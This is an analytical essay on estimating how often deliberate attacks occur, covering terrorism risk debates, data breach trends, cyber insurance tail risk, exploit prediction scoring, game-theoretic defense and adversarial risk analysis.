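### What the attacker knows

Even if the analysis stays secret, an attacker may have better information. Brown and Cox imagine two attack plans that would each kill a million people if successful. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or protect lightly against both, cutting the toll of either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one plan and cares only about whether it succeeds.

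With no further information, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which has a 30% chance of working. Heavy protection against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while light protection against both saves 576,000.

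The table extends their example by giving the expected deaths for each combination. In the last column, the attacker can research both plans and uses plan A if both would work.

| Defense | No research possible | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

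If the defender doesn't know which column applies, Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimization*, which means choosing the defense whose worst result is least bad. Here, that defense is light protection against both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths.

They also argue that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then gives up if neither would work. The number of attacks (threat events, in FAIR's terms) does fall, from 1 to 0.72. But the chance of a successful attack (a loss event) rises from 60% to 72%, and the table shows more expected deaths in the last column than in the first for two of the three defenses.

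Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have. Both are partly right. The defender needs to know only how likely it is that the attacker could do the research, not what the research found. If the choice is between the first two columns of the table, heavy protection against B is better when the chance that the attacker can research B is below 62.5%, and light protection against both is better when it is higher. Analysts can therefore express their uncertainty about the attacker's knowledge as a probability, as Ezell and colleagues maintained, but only for possibilities they have thought of.

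Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows how a fact that a defender doesn't suspect can mislead them. The defender has records of two types of attack and can afford better protection against only one. The defender knows only what is in the last row of the table, while the attackers also know which attacks their elite members carried out.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
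| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees that type A succeeds four times as often as type B and improves the protection against it. But both groups succeed more often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite members nearly always used it. If everyone now switches to type B and the success rates hold, successful attacks rise from 615 to about 1,029.

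The figures are hypothetical, and the 91% comes from just 11 attacks. Brown and Cox also don't explain why elite attackers hardly ever chose the method that worked best for them. If opportunities for type B were scarce, few attackers could switch to it. Ezell complained that such toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is correct, and the example shows that relying on past success rates can lead to the wrong defense, but not how often this happens in practice.

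The nearest equivalent in computer security is a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. The risk manager quoted in *Modelling cyber risk* argues that a bank cannot model its exposure to these attacks. A bank cannot say which flaw criminals will use, but it might still estimate how often such attacks have hit banks, much as an insurer can allow for an occasional bad year without knowing its cause.

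Brown and Cox also doubt that experts can predict what opponents will do at all. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts, which they say found experts slightly less useful than random guesses. Forecasters did better in the later competition that Moore, Swift and colleagues analyzed. Neither result establishes how well an analyst can predict a small group's secret decision.

Because some of the relevant knowledge is hidden, relying on a single best guess is dangerous. Defenders can still use a range of probabilities and choose defenses that work tolerably well across it.

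### Many attackers at once

The terrorism examples involve a single attacker or a small organization, whereas many criminals may be interested in the same kind of company. Suppose that 10,000 criminals each have a 1% chance of attacking firms in some industry in a given year, and that they decide independently. The expected number of attacks is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the total will be between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of years. The total is fairly steady even though nobody could predict what any one criminal will do.

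This is the best reply to the idea that free choices cannot have a rate, but it depends on the criminals deciding independently. A new tool that doubled each criminal's chance of attacking would double the total, just as a flaw in shared software raises claims from all of an insurer's customers at once. Historical data is needed to tell whether real attack totals have stayed steady.

The reply also applies poorly to a state intelligence agency interested in one particular company. There may be only one such attacker, and an average over thousands of unrelated criminals is a poor guide to its plans.

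Yearly death totals can be useful even for terrorism. The security writer Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes an analysis that compares deaths from terrorism with those from other causes. In the United States and Canada, terrorism deaths would have to rise 35-fold to reach an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, the analysis's threshold for when a risk begins to become unacceptable. The estimated rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten and the risk would still be below that threshold.

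But the rate depends on existing defenses here too. The low number of deaths may partly result from what governments already spend on preventing attacks. That low number can support the analysis's conclusion that governments don't need to spend much more, but it doesn't show that they could safely spend less.

### The likelihood implied by a budget

Defenders of quantification also reply that a company cannot avoid judging how likely attacks are. In *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, Schneier (2008) describes dividing a security budget among different risks as a decision businesses make all the time. That decision implies some judgment about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down.

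Suppose a company pays $300,000 a year for protection against ransomware, and an attack would cost it $3 million. If the company's only aim is to avoid losses, the spending makes sense on average only if it prevents at least 0.1 attacks a year. If the same company refuses to pay $40,000 a year for a measure against a $2 million theft by an insider, it is acting as though the measure would prevent fewer than 0.02 thefts a year. A manager who makes these two decisions is making a judgment about both rates, even while saying that they are unknowable.

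Jack Jones, a co-founder of RiskLens, asks in the company's *Cyber Risk Quantification Too "Rosy"?* how anyone could choose between "high" and "medium" without relying on some sort of data.

The reply is sound but limited. The budget gives only an upper or lower bound, and the manager's implied judgment may be no better than a guess. The implied figures are also rates of prevented losses, the difference between losses with and without the defense, and displacement changes that difference. In the two-site example, hardening site A prevents 0.36 losses a year if no attackers move and none if they all do.

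A company can also justify spending on security without estimating a rate of attack. Parker wanted to replace risk estimates with "diligence", meaning that a company should meet legal requirements, exceed what similar organizations do, and adopt both well-known controls and more powerful new ones. This is practical advice for a company with no useful data on rare attacks, and it protects managers from accusations of negligence. But the company still has to decide which controls to buy first and when to stop, and if it copies its peers, it adopts whatever likelihoods their budgets imply.

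## How stable have attack rates been, and have forecasts of them held up?

If critics are right that attackers adapt too much for past rates to be a guide, attack totals should change erratically, and forecasts based on those rates should fail. Records of data breaches go back far enough to check the totals. Fewer people have checked the forecasts, and most of the good tests cover periods of a month or less.

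### Did data breaches become more common?

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, examined ten years of US data breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit. They used the 2,253 breaches with a known number of exposed records and divided them into malicious breaches, such as hacking and theft by insiders, and negligent ones, such as lost laptops. They fitted curves to the daily counts, from a flat line to curves with several bends, and penalized each for its complexity.

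A constant rate was the best model for both malicious and negligent breaches. Malicious breaches became public at an average of 0.2 a day, or about 73 a year, and negligent ones at about 133 a year. The sizes of the breaches showed no trend either. The daily counts varied more than a Poisson process would predict, which could mean that different kinds of breach each have their own rate.

This contradicted security companies that had reported alarming increases. One had announced a 493% rise in exposed records in a year, partly because of a breach whose size was later corrected from 200 million records to 3.1 million, which reduced the rise to 282%. Edwards and colleagues simulated their model, in which nothing changes over time, and found a rise that large in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. A few enormous breaches dominate the total, so it varies widely even if the underlying process is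 constant.

They made the same argument about a reported 62% rise in the number of breaches, saying that such a rise occurred in 14% of simulated comparisons. That frequency is hard to reconcile with their own published rates, which imply a yearly total averaging about 206 with a standard deviation of about 16. At those rates, a 62% rise should almost never happen. A large swing in the number of breaches would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a trend, even though large swings in records exposed are weak evidence.

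*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) studied 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. The overall rate of large breaches was still flat, but hacks by outsiders grew by about 8% a year, and hacks that exposed more than a million records grew by about 19% a year. On the paper's fitted curve, these largest hacks rose from fewer than two a year in 2005 to about 18 a year in 2017.

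Both findings can be true if other kinds of breach became rarer as hacks became more common. Insider breaches and card fraud made up 40% of the breaches that Edwards and colleagues counted as malicious. The trend also differed by location. An earlier study, *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015), found that the rate of large breaches was stable in the United States but grew significantly elsewhere.

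Late reporting makes recent trends hard to judge, and it made Cyentia's latest figures appear to show a fall. According to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), companies disclose only about 80% of breaches affecting more than 500 Californians within four quarters of the breach, and 90% within six. The share disclosed in the first quarter rose until 2014 and then fell until 2017, so a fixed correction for the delay would not have worked.

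Edwards and colleagues suggested that the rate might have stayed flat because attackers and defenders improved at about the same speed. They called this a "Red Queen" effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They did not test this explanation, and the rate could also have stayed flat because neither side changed much. If they are right, the rate describes companies that keep improving their defenses, and a company that stopped doing so could not rely on it.

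### Forecasts of the largest breaches

For their first forecast, Edwards and colleagues fitted their model to data up to September 2014 and used it to predict the following year. The total number of exposed records fell within the model's 95% range, though the range was wide. The year included thefts of 80 million records from the insurer Anthem and 37 million from the dating site Ashley Madison. Two breaches of those sizes occurred together in only about 1% of the simulated years.

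They then forecast a 25.7% chance of at least one malicious breach of 80 million records or more by September 2018, and a 16.2% chance of one of 130 million or more. In that period Yahoo disclosed a breach that turned out to affect 3 billion accounts, and Equifax disclosed one of about 145 million records. The Yahoo theft dates from 2013, but the model counts breaches from the day they become public. A 16.2% chance of at least one breach of 130 million records or more implies about a 1.4% chance of two or more. This is only one three-year period, but it suggests that the model gave too little weight to very large breaches.

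Wheatley and colleagues' median forecast for the last six months of 2018 was 0.5 billion hacked records in the United States, with a 5% chance of more than about 7 billion. When they wrote up the result, the count was about 4.5 billion, which they described as close to the median, although it was nine times as large. The count was below their 90th percentile of 5.4 billion, so the forecast did not fail, but few outcomes would have fallen outside a range this wide. An insurer could use the forecast to decide how much capital to hold, but it would be of little help in setting a price.

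These are mainly failures to predict the size of breaches. The number of breaches per year was much steadier, and a trend of 8% a year is small compared with the other errors in these estimates.

### The mix of attacks changes faster than the total

The total number of attacks can hold steady while the attacks an insurer covers increase. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, analyzed a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. They could use only 3,792, because the rest lacked a known financial loss or details of the company.

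Extortion and phishing became more frequent over time, while privacy violations, identity fraud, malicious data breaches and card skimming became less frequent. The fall in malicious breaches appears to conflict with the growth in hacks that Wheatley and colleagues found, but the two studies cover different years. The later years in this database are also probably incomplete, because a company's financial loss can take a long time to become public.

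Malavasi and colleagues then asked whether an insurer could cover such losses. For a hypothetical large US financial company worth $1 billion, they calculated the most it would pay for cover of up to $100 million per loss, and how wealthy an insurer would have to be to accept that price. For extortion, the required wealth fell within three years from about $1.1 trillion (e⁷ times the company's own wealth) to less than $1 billion. They concluded that a risk that changes this quickly is uninsurable because no insurer can adjust its capital so fast.

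The swing comes from the *tail parameter* τ, which describes how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. For very large losses, the chance of exceeding an amount y is roughly proportional to

y^(−τ)

If τ is 2, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely. If τ is below 1, the probability falls more slowly than the loss grows, so the expected loss is infinite. In the model, τ for extortion rose from below 1 to above 1.

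The policy is capped, though, so the insurer's expected payout is finite in every year. What makes the required wealth explode is a thin margin. For an insurer with one of the standard attitudes to risk that they tried, the wealth it needs is approximately

W = σ² / (2 × (P − E))

where P is the premium, E is the expected payout and σ is the payout's standard deviation. Suppose σ is $30 million. If the premium exceeds the expected payout by $1 million, the insurer needs about $450 million. If it exceeds it by only $400, the insurer needs more than $1 trillion. A modest change in the risk can therefore produce an enormous change in W.

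There are two other reasons not to rely on the $1.1 trillion figure. The database had only 110 usable extortion events in about 12 years. In an appendix, Malavasi and colleagues used a statistical criterion to select the best model, and in that model τ does not change over time. The finding that different attacks have different trends is better supported than the finding about insurability.

Ransomware claims climbed from about 2019, and insurance prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, just after the time when, on the model's more optimistic estimates, extortion was supposed to become easier to insure. Insurers kept selling cover, however, and one-year contracts let them correct the prices that the changed rate had made wrong.

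### Claims, prices and warnings in 2026

Insurers may now be facing a similar change. In *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (September 8, on the trade site Insurance Business), Recamara (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's has warned that attackers can now scan networks for weaknesses at machine speed, often faster than defenders can fix them. This shortens an attack from weeks to hours. Moody's also found that AI had so far strengthened existing techniques, such as phishing and adaptive malware, without introducing new categories of threat.

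These are judgments about what attackers can do. The same article also reports less dramatic measurements, though they cover the value of insurance claims rather than how often attacks occur. The insurer Allianz Commercial found that ransomware accounts for about 60% of the value of large cyber claims, and that the overall severity of claims has eased somewhat.

Peters and Eian, two analysts at the Norwegian security company Mnemonic whose forecasting model appears below, cite a report by US insurance regulators which says that reported cyber claims rose by about 40% in 2024. This figure is closer to a frequency, but it measures growth in total claims rather than claims per policy. If insurers also sold 20% more policies, for example, claims per policy would have risen by only about 17%. The year 2024 is also too early to show the effect of the AI systems that worry Moody's in 2026.

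Insurers can lower prices while warnings are rising because they set each year's prices largely from past claims, and easing severity supports lower prices. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will double the frequency of claims over the next year, and that otherwise nothing will change. It should then add 30% to its expected losses. But if it raises its prices to match and its competitors don't, it will lose customers now in return for protection it may not need. It can instead wait and raise prices at the next renewal if the attacks come. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence that insurers disbelieve the warnings, and the warnings are not evidence that claims have risen.

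According to Recamara, the reinsurer Munich Re estimated total cyber insurance premiums worldwide at $15.3 billion in 2024 and expects them to pass $30 billion by 2030. Total premiums can double even while the price of the same cover falls, if enough new customers buy it.

### Why so few forecasts have been tested

Insurance prices are at least tested by later claims. Vilhelm Verendel's 2009 review of research on quantified security found that such testing was unusual. Researchers had spent almost three decades proposing ways to express security as a number, but had seldom compared the numbers with what later happened. Verendel concluded that it was still unclear whether the methods worked. The review is old, but it is consistent with Jack Jones's reply to FAIR's critics, which didn't mention any tests.

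Part of the difficulty is that some security claims cannot be proved wrong. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack nobody has thought of may still succeed. Suppose an expert says that a company will be insecure unless its staff change their passwords every month. If the company ignores this advice and goes ten years without an attack, the expert can still say it was lucky. Herley worried that such advice accumulates because nobody can ever show that a precaution is unnecessary.

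A rate is easier to test. If an analyst says that companies without monthly password changes suffer 0.2 thefts a year, then 200 such companies should suffer about 40 a year, and a total of 10 would show that the analyst was wrong. This is one of the better arguments for quantification, and it holds even if the first estimate is inaccurate. But the test only works if somebody collects data on all 200 companies and the companies are comparable.

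### When better-secured firms look worse

Comparability is a serious problem. In *SoK*, a survey of empirical research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) describe studies in which companies that spent more on security, or installed more software updates, suffered more compromises. Taken at face value, these findings would mean that security measures make companies less secure.

Their explanation is that the simple comparisons leave out *threat*, meaning how much attackers want to get in, and *exposure*, meaning how much there is to attack. Companies that face more of both tend to spend more on protection. In the following invented example, good security halves the chance of a compromise for every company:

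| Companies | Well secured | Poorly secured |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Rarely targeted | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The well-secured companies do worse overall only because most of them are heavily targeted. An analyst who sees only the last row will wrongly conclude that good security raises the risk by almost half.

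Woods and Böhme propose a causal model in which security, threat and exposure each affect the outcome. Researchers can't observe these factors directly, so they infer them from indicators. For security, an indicator might be how quickly a company installs updates or how many of its systems are open to the internet. Any one indicator can mislead, since a company may install updates promptly but have weak passwords. Woods and Böhme found that security helps explain which companies are compromised once studies account for threat and exposure, especially in studies that use several indicators of security.

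A model can predict quite well whether a particular company will be attacked by learning that companies with large security teams get attacked. An insurer could reasonably use that model to set a premium, but it would be a bad guide to whether the company should dismiss its security team. Success at predicting who will be attacked is little evidence that a model can predict what a defense will change.

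### A forecast for every software flaw

The most thoroughly tested public forecasts of deliberate attacks come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which forecasts attacks on software flaws over the next 30 days. Companies use these forecasts to decide which flaws to fix first, because they discover far more than they can fix. In one study, the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws per month.

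The first version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It used 16 facts about each flaw to predict exploitation within a year of publication. Its makers tested it on flaws from a later period than those used to build it, which is the right way to test a forecast. Users said a one-year forecast was impractical because they plan repairs about a month ahead, so the second version predicted exploitation within 30 days.

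The third version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, used 1,477 variables, including whether someone has published working attack code, how often people mention a flaw on social media and which company makes the software. The data on attacks came from networks of sensors that recognize attempts. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%.

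In a test on data from December 2022, 78.5% of the flaws that the model flagged at its recommended cutoff were later attacked, and the model flagged 67.8% of all the flaws that were attacked. So if attackers target 1,000 flaws in a month, a company following the model would fix about 864 flaws, of which about 678 would be attacked. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* reports that catching the same share of attacked flaws with the standard severity score would take about eight times as much work. That score measures how bad a flaw is, which predicts attacks poorly. Later versions of the model have improved further, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a gain of 23% for the one released in June 2026.

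These are good results for a forecast of human choices, and they count against the strongest form of the adaptation objection. But EPSS can adjust as attackers adapt, because it recalculates every score daily and each forecast covers only a month. If someone publishes attack code for a vulnerability on Tuesday, its score can rise on Wednesday.

The recorded outcomes also depend on who is monitoring for attacks. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. The third version's sensors had detected attacks on about that many in six and a half years. Attackers may have become busier, but an increase this large within a few years must mostly reflect better data collection.

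*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS also ignores a company's own defenses and the damage an attack would do, and that its makers do not publish the underlying data, model or code. EPSS cannot score flaws that nobody has disclosed, so it cannot forecast zero-day attacks. The sensors mostly detect attacks by known signatures, so they can miss new kinds. EPSS forecasts threat events anywhere in the world, not losses at a particular company.

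### A forecast for every machine

In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) try to replace the expert's guess at FAIR's loss event frequency with a forecast from a company's own data. They used 12 weeks of records from Mnemonic, which monitors its customers' computers for attacks, covering 110,924 machines in 23 organizations. Their model estimates the probability that each machine will be involved in a security incident in the following week, based on the machine's exposure, weaknesses and security controls, as well as threats and any incident in the current week.

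They trained the model on all the weeks up to a given date, tested it on the next week, then moved forward a week and repeated the process. The results need some interpretation:

- *Accuracy* averaged 99.87%, which means almost nothing. Only 0.134% of the cases were incidents, so a model that always answered "no" would score the same.
- The *ROC-AUC*, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen machine that has an incident above one that doesn't, averaged 0.90. A coin toss would score 0.5.
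- The *PR-AUC*, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different levels of caution, was 0.23. This is far better than chance, but most alarms would still be false.
- The *calibration slope*, which should be 1, averaged 1.00 but ranged from 0.72 to 1.30 from week to week.

One week was much worse than the others. Peters and Eian think that attackers' behavior or the organizations' systems or security procedures had temporarily changed, and they recommend retraining the model continuously.

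The best predictor of an incident was an incident on the same machine the week before. This is consistent with attackers returning to easy targets, as burglars do, although some cases may be a single incident that lasted into a second week. Either way, events on a machine are not independent over time, which violates an assumption of the Poisson formula.

Incidents were also not independent across machines. The variance of the weekly totals was about 37 times what it would have been if each machine's risk were separate. The share of machines involved in an incident ranged from 0.06% to 0.27% a week, or very roughly from 50 to 210 machines. If machines were independent and the risk constant, a total averaging about 106 would usually stay between 85 and 127. An organization that added up its machines' probabilities and treated them as independent would get a reasonable average but greatly underestimate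 the chance of a week with many incidents.

The test also doesn't provide everything a FAIR analyst needs. An "incident" is a case that Mnemonic's staff reported, which may not be a confirmed break-in and may not have caused any loss. The model doesn't account for attacks that the monitoring missed, and it excludes machines without monitoring. Peters and Eian describe how to combine the forecasts into one for a whole organization, but leave modeling dependence between machines to future work. Twelve weeks is too short to learn much about rare and serious attacks. Peters and Eian work for the company that supplied the data and cannot release it, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

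### How far ahead, and for whom?

Changes in attackers' behavior matter less for short forecasts than for long ones. If hacks grow by 8% a year, an estimate made today will be about 7% too low next year and about a third too low in five years. For hacks of more than a million records, growing at 19% a year, a five-year-old rate would be too low by a factor of about 2.4. Over a single year, both errors are small compared with the factor of 25 that came from Cyentia's choice of denominator. For a one-year estimate, what the source counted therefore usually matters more than whether attackers have changed since. The exception is a sudden break, such as the rise of ransomware, which no trend line would have predicted.

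Rates have been most useful for large groups over short periods. An insurer with thousands of customers can use last year's claims to set next year's prices, as long as it holds capital for a bad year and can change its prices afterward. A company can use EPSS to choose which vulnerabilities to patch this month. Peters and Eian's model can probably help a security team decide which machines to examine this week.

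There is less evidence that forecasts hold up for a whole company over a year. Peters and Eian note that earlier models of entire organizations generally predicted less well than models of single machines, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. An analyst can still start from the rate for similar companies and adjust it, but Woods and Böhme's work shows how easily that adjustment can go in the wrong direction.

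None of these tests applies to a forecast of one scenario at one company over several years, such as the theft of a particular database. The event is too rare for the company to learn from its own record, and over several years attackers can change their methods and the company can change its defenses. An estimate of 0.2 thefts a year may still be the best available basis for a decision, but the evidence for it comes from the wider group of companies, and the analyst has to judge how well it applies to this database.

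## Can the attacker's decision be modeled instead of assumed?

A company can't tell from a past rate of attacks what attackers will do after it changes its defenses. Guikema and Aven (2010), in *Assessing risk from intelligent attacks*, note that the new probability of attack is hard to assess because the attackers' motives are so uncertain.

Analysts have three main alternatives to assuming a fixed attack frequency. They can use game theory to work out the best moves for attacker and defender. They can put probabilities on the attacker's motives and calculate which target the attacker would choose. Or they can assume that an attack happens and study only its result.

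### Working out both sides' best moves

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best move depends on the other's. Suppose a company has two sites and one night guard. A theft costs it $3 million at site A and $1 million at site B. The thief gains whatever the company loses. A theft attempt always fails at a guarded site and always succeeds at an unguarded one.

If the guard is always at A, the thief will go to B and take $1 million. The company can do better by choosing at random. If the guard is at A with probability p, the thief expects 3(1 − p) million dollars from A and p million from B. The two are equal when p is 0.75, and the thief then expects $750,000 from either site. The company should therefore guard A on about three nights out of four.

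The same reasoning applied to the thief gives a probability of attack for each site. The thief should try A only a quarter of the time, although it is worth three times as much, because the guard is usually there. The guard's and the thief's strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The probability of attack is an output of the analysis, as the National Research Council's committee wanted.

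Security researchers often use a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender commits to a plan first and attackers observe it before they respond. The thief might learn that the guard is at A on 75% of nights without knowing where the guard will be tonight. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) cites a proof that, for a broad class of these games, the defender's best plan is still an equilibrium strategy if attackers cannot observe it.

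The company loses an average of $750,000 per attempt whatever the thief's motives, since the average is the same at both sites. But the prediction that the thief will try A a quarter of the time holds only if each side knows what the other wants and calculates correctly. A spy who only wants documents kept at B will go there every time, and a company that knew this could guard B every night and lose nothing. The game also doesn't show how often a thief will come.

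*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 technical papers and found that most of the models have one attacker and one defender, and that the defender usually knows which actions the attacker can take and how much the attacker values each outcome. Some models use a *Bayesian game*, in which the defender is unsure what type of attacker it faces, but these typically allow for only a few types.

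The payoffs are often arbitrary too. In one example that Collins and colleagues discuss, a false alarm is assumed, for no particular reason, to be 20% as bad as a breach. To their knowledge, companies hardly use game theory for security decisions. Collins and colleagues did not examine how well the models match real-world measurements, because researchers don't yet know how to measure many of the inputs.

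Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, try to replace arbitrary payoffs with estimates. Their game models when a company should cut off part of its network after suspicious activity begins. They take the company's losses from a FAIR simulation based on the 2023 attack on the casino operator MGM Resorts, and the attacker's chance of success (74%) from a standard scoring system for software flaws. But the simulation's inputs still include an assumed frequency of 0.5 to 2 attempts a year. They also calibrate and validate the model on the same 2023 incidents, so the validation doesn't test whether it can predict new ones.

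Other researchers have compared game models with human behavior. In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) had people attack three flawed programs in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the aim is to reach a hidden piece of text. One defense secretly led intruders to a decoy. The researchers warn that a defender's real payoffs may differ from the model's if attackers do not behave as expected. But participants tried the programs in a fixed order, so the exercise could not test how attackers choose a target.

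Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021), in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, paired a game with three decoy computers and recorded more than 200 sessions on them. The decoys blocked some of the intruders' commands or answered them with insults. Some intruders ignored this, while others sent insults back. No obvious payoffs would have predicted these reactions.

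### Putting probabilities on the attacker's motives

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines game theory with ordinary risk analysis. The analyst advises only the defender and treats the attacker's decision as uncertain. The slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) object to the usual game-theoretic assumption that both sides know each other's preferences and beliefs. Instead, the defender describes its beliefs about the attacker, using past behavior, expert knowledge or, if it has neither, a deliberately uninformative distribution.

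The calculation has four steps:

1. Put a probability distribution on each thing the defender doesn't know about the attacker, such as how much the attacker values each target.
2. Draw one value from each distribution, which gives one possible attacker.
3. Work out which action would be best for that attacker, given the defenses.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is its estimated probability.

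The defender then repeats the whole procedure for each set of defenses it might buy.

We can apply this to the company in the displacement example, which has two sites and faces one attack a year. An attacker's expected gain from a site is its value to the attacker times the chance of success, so the attacker chooses A if

(value of A ÷ value of B) × (success at A ÷ success at B) > 1

The defender doesn't know the value ratio but thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0.6 to 4.6. If half of all attacks succeed at either site, the attacker chooses A whenever the ratio is above 1. Ratios above 1 cover 3.6 of the range's 4 units, so the probability that the attacker chooses A is 0.90.

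Now suppose the company hardens A so that only 25% of attacks there succeed. The attacker will choose A only if it is worth more than twice as much as B, which has a probability of 2.6 ÷ 4 = 0.65. The expected losses are then

0.65 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.34

An analyst who kept the old 90%/10% split would get 0.275. The table also includes the case where only 10% of attacks on A succeed.

| Success at A | Value ratio needed to choose A | Probability of choosing A | Losses a year | Losses a year with the old split |
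|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | Above 2 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.275 |
| 10% | Above 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the company has spent the most on site A and gained nothing, because every attacker now goes to B. On these assumptions, hardening A alone helps most when it lowers the attackers' success rate there to about 23%. Lowering the rate to 25% at both sites would reduce losses to 0.25 a year. The share of attackers who move from A to B, which was an unknown in the displacement formula, can now be calculated. It is 28% in the second row and 100% in the third. The example still assumes one attack each year. If some attackers gave up instead of moving to B, hardening A would look better.

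The attacker in this example can see the defenses. If both sides act without seeing each other's choice, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do. That may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Rios and colleagues suggest stopping when the defender has no more information to add and using a plain probability at that level. This is sensible, but it still assumes part of the attacker's reasoning.

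### A competitor who might attack

Researchers have applied the method to several security problems, including harmful acts by insiders (*Insider threat modeling*, 2019). *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) works through a small case in which an attack is worthwhile only if the defender has no protection, so the defender should buy protection.

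The most detailed example comes from Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*. They simplified and disguised the case of a real Spanish document-management company with 60 staff. A competitor might flood its website with traffic to win its customers. The competitor can make up to 30 attempts in a year, each lasting about four hours if it succeeds. The main inputs on the attacker's side are:

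- *Gain:* the customers that the company loses, worth up to €1.5 million. The company would lose them all after 120 to 192 hours offline.
- *Cost:* €792 per attempt to rent a network of hijacked computers.
- *Risk:* a 0.2% chance of detection per attempt, with an average cost of €2.43 million if caught.
- *Attitude to risk:* the competitor is willing to gamble.

Rios Insua and colleagues put distributions around most of these figures and simulated the competitor's decision 1,000 times for each level of protection. With no protection, the competitor attacked in every run and made at least 18 attempts. The strongest protection costs €12,000 and can absorb far more traffic than the competitor can send. The competitor never attacked when this protection was in place, and the recommended purchases include it.

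Some of the guesses could be quite wrong without changing the competitor's decision. Against an unprotected company, 30 attempts would cost the competitor about €24,000 and carry a 6% chance of detection, which amounts to an average penalty of about €142,000. The gain would be roughly €0.9 million to €1.5 million. If the chance of detection were 1% per attempt, five times the estimate, a competitor who cared only about the average result would still profit from 30 attempts.

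The competitor's attitude to risk matters much more. With a cheaper protection costing €4,800, only about 3% of attempts would get through. Thirty attempts would then gain the competitor about €27,000 to €44,000 on average, while the rental and the average penalty would still total about €165,000. The competitor also attacked in every run at this level, presumably because of its assumed liking for risk. A more cautious competitor would probably not attack, and the company could then save €7,200 a year by buying the cheaper protection.

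The prediction of certain attack also depends on the assumption that the company has a competitor willing to consider a crime. Most companies probably don't, since only 3% of businesses in the UK government's survey reported any cyber crime other than phishing. If one company in 50 has such a competitor, an unprotected company that knows nothing about its own competitors should put the chance of such an attack at 2%, not 100%. The analyst needs another source for the share of companies with such a competitor, because the attacker's calculation doesn't supply it.

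Rios Insua and colleagues report no test of the model against real attacks. They acknowledge that many inputs are judgments and recommend checking whether small changes in these inputs would alter the recommended purchases.

### Assuming that the attack happens

An analyst can also leave out the attacker's decision and ask what would happen if somebody attacked. Companies do this when they hire a "red team" to try to break into their systems, or when they work through a stress scenario, such as a week without their main database. In FAIR's terms, they estimate susceptibility and the size of the loss but not threat event frequency.

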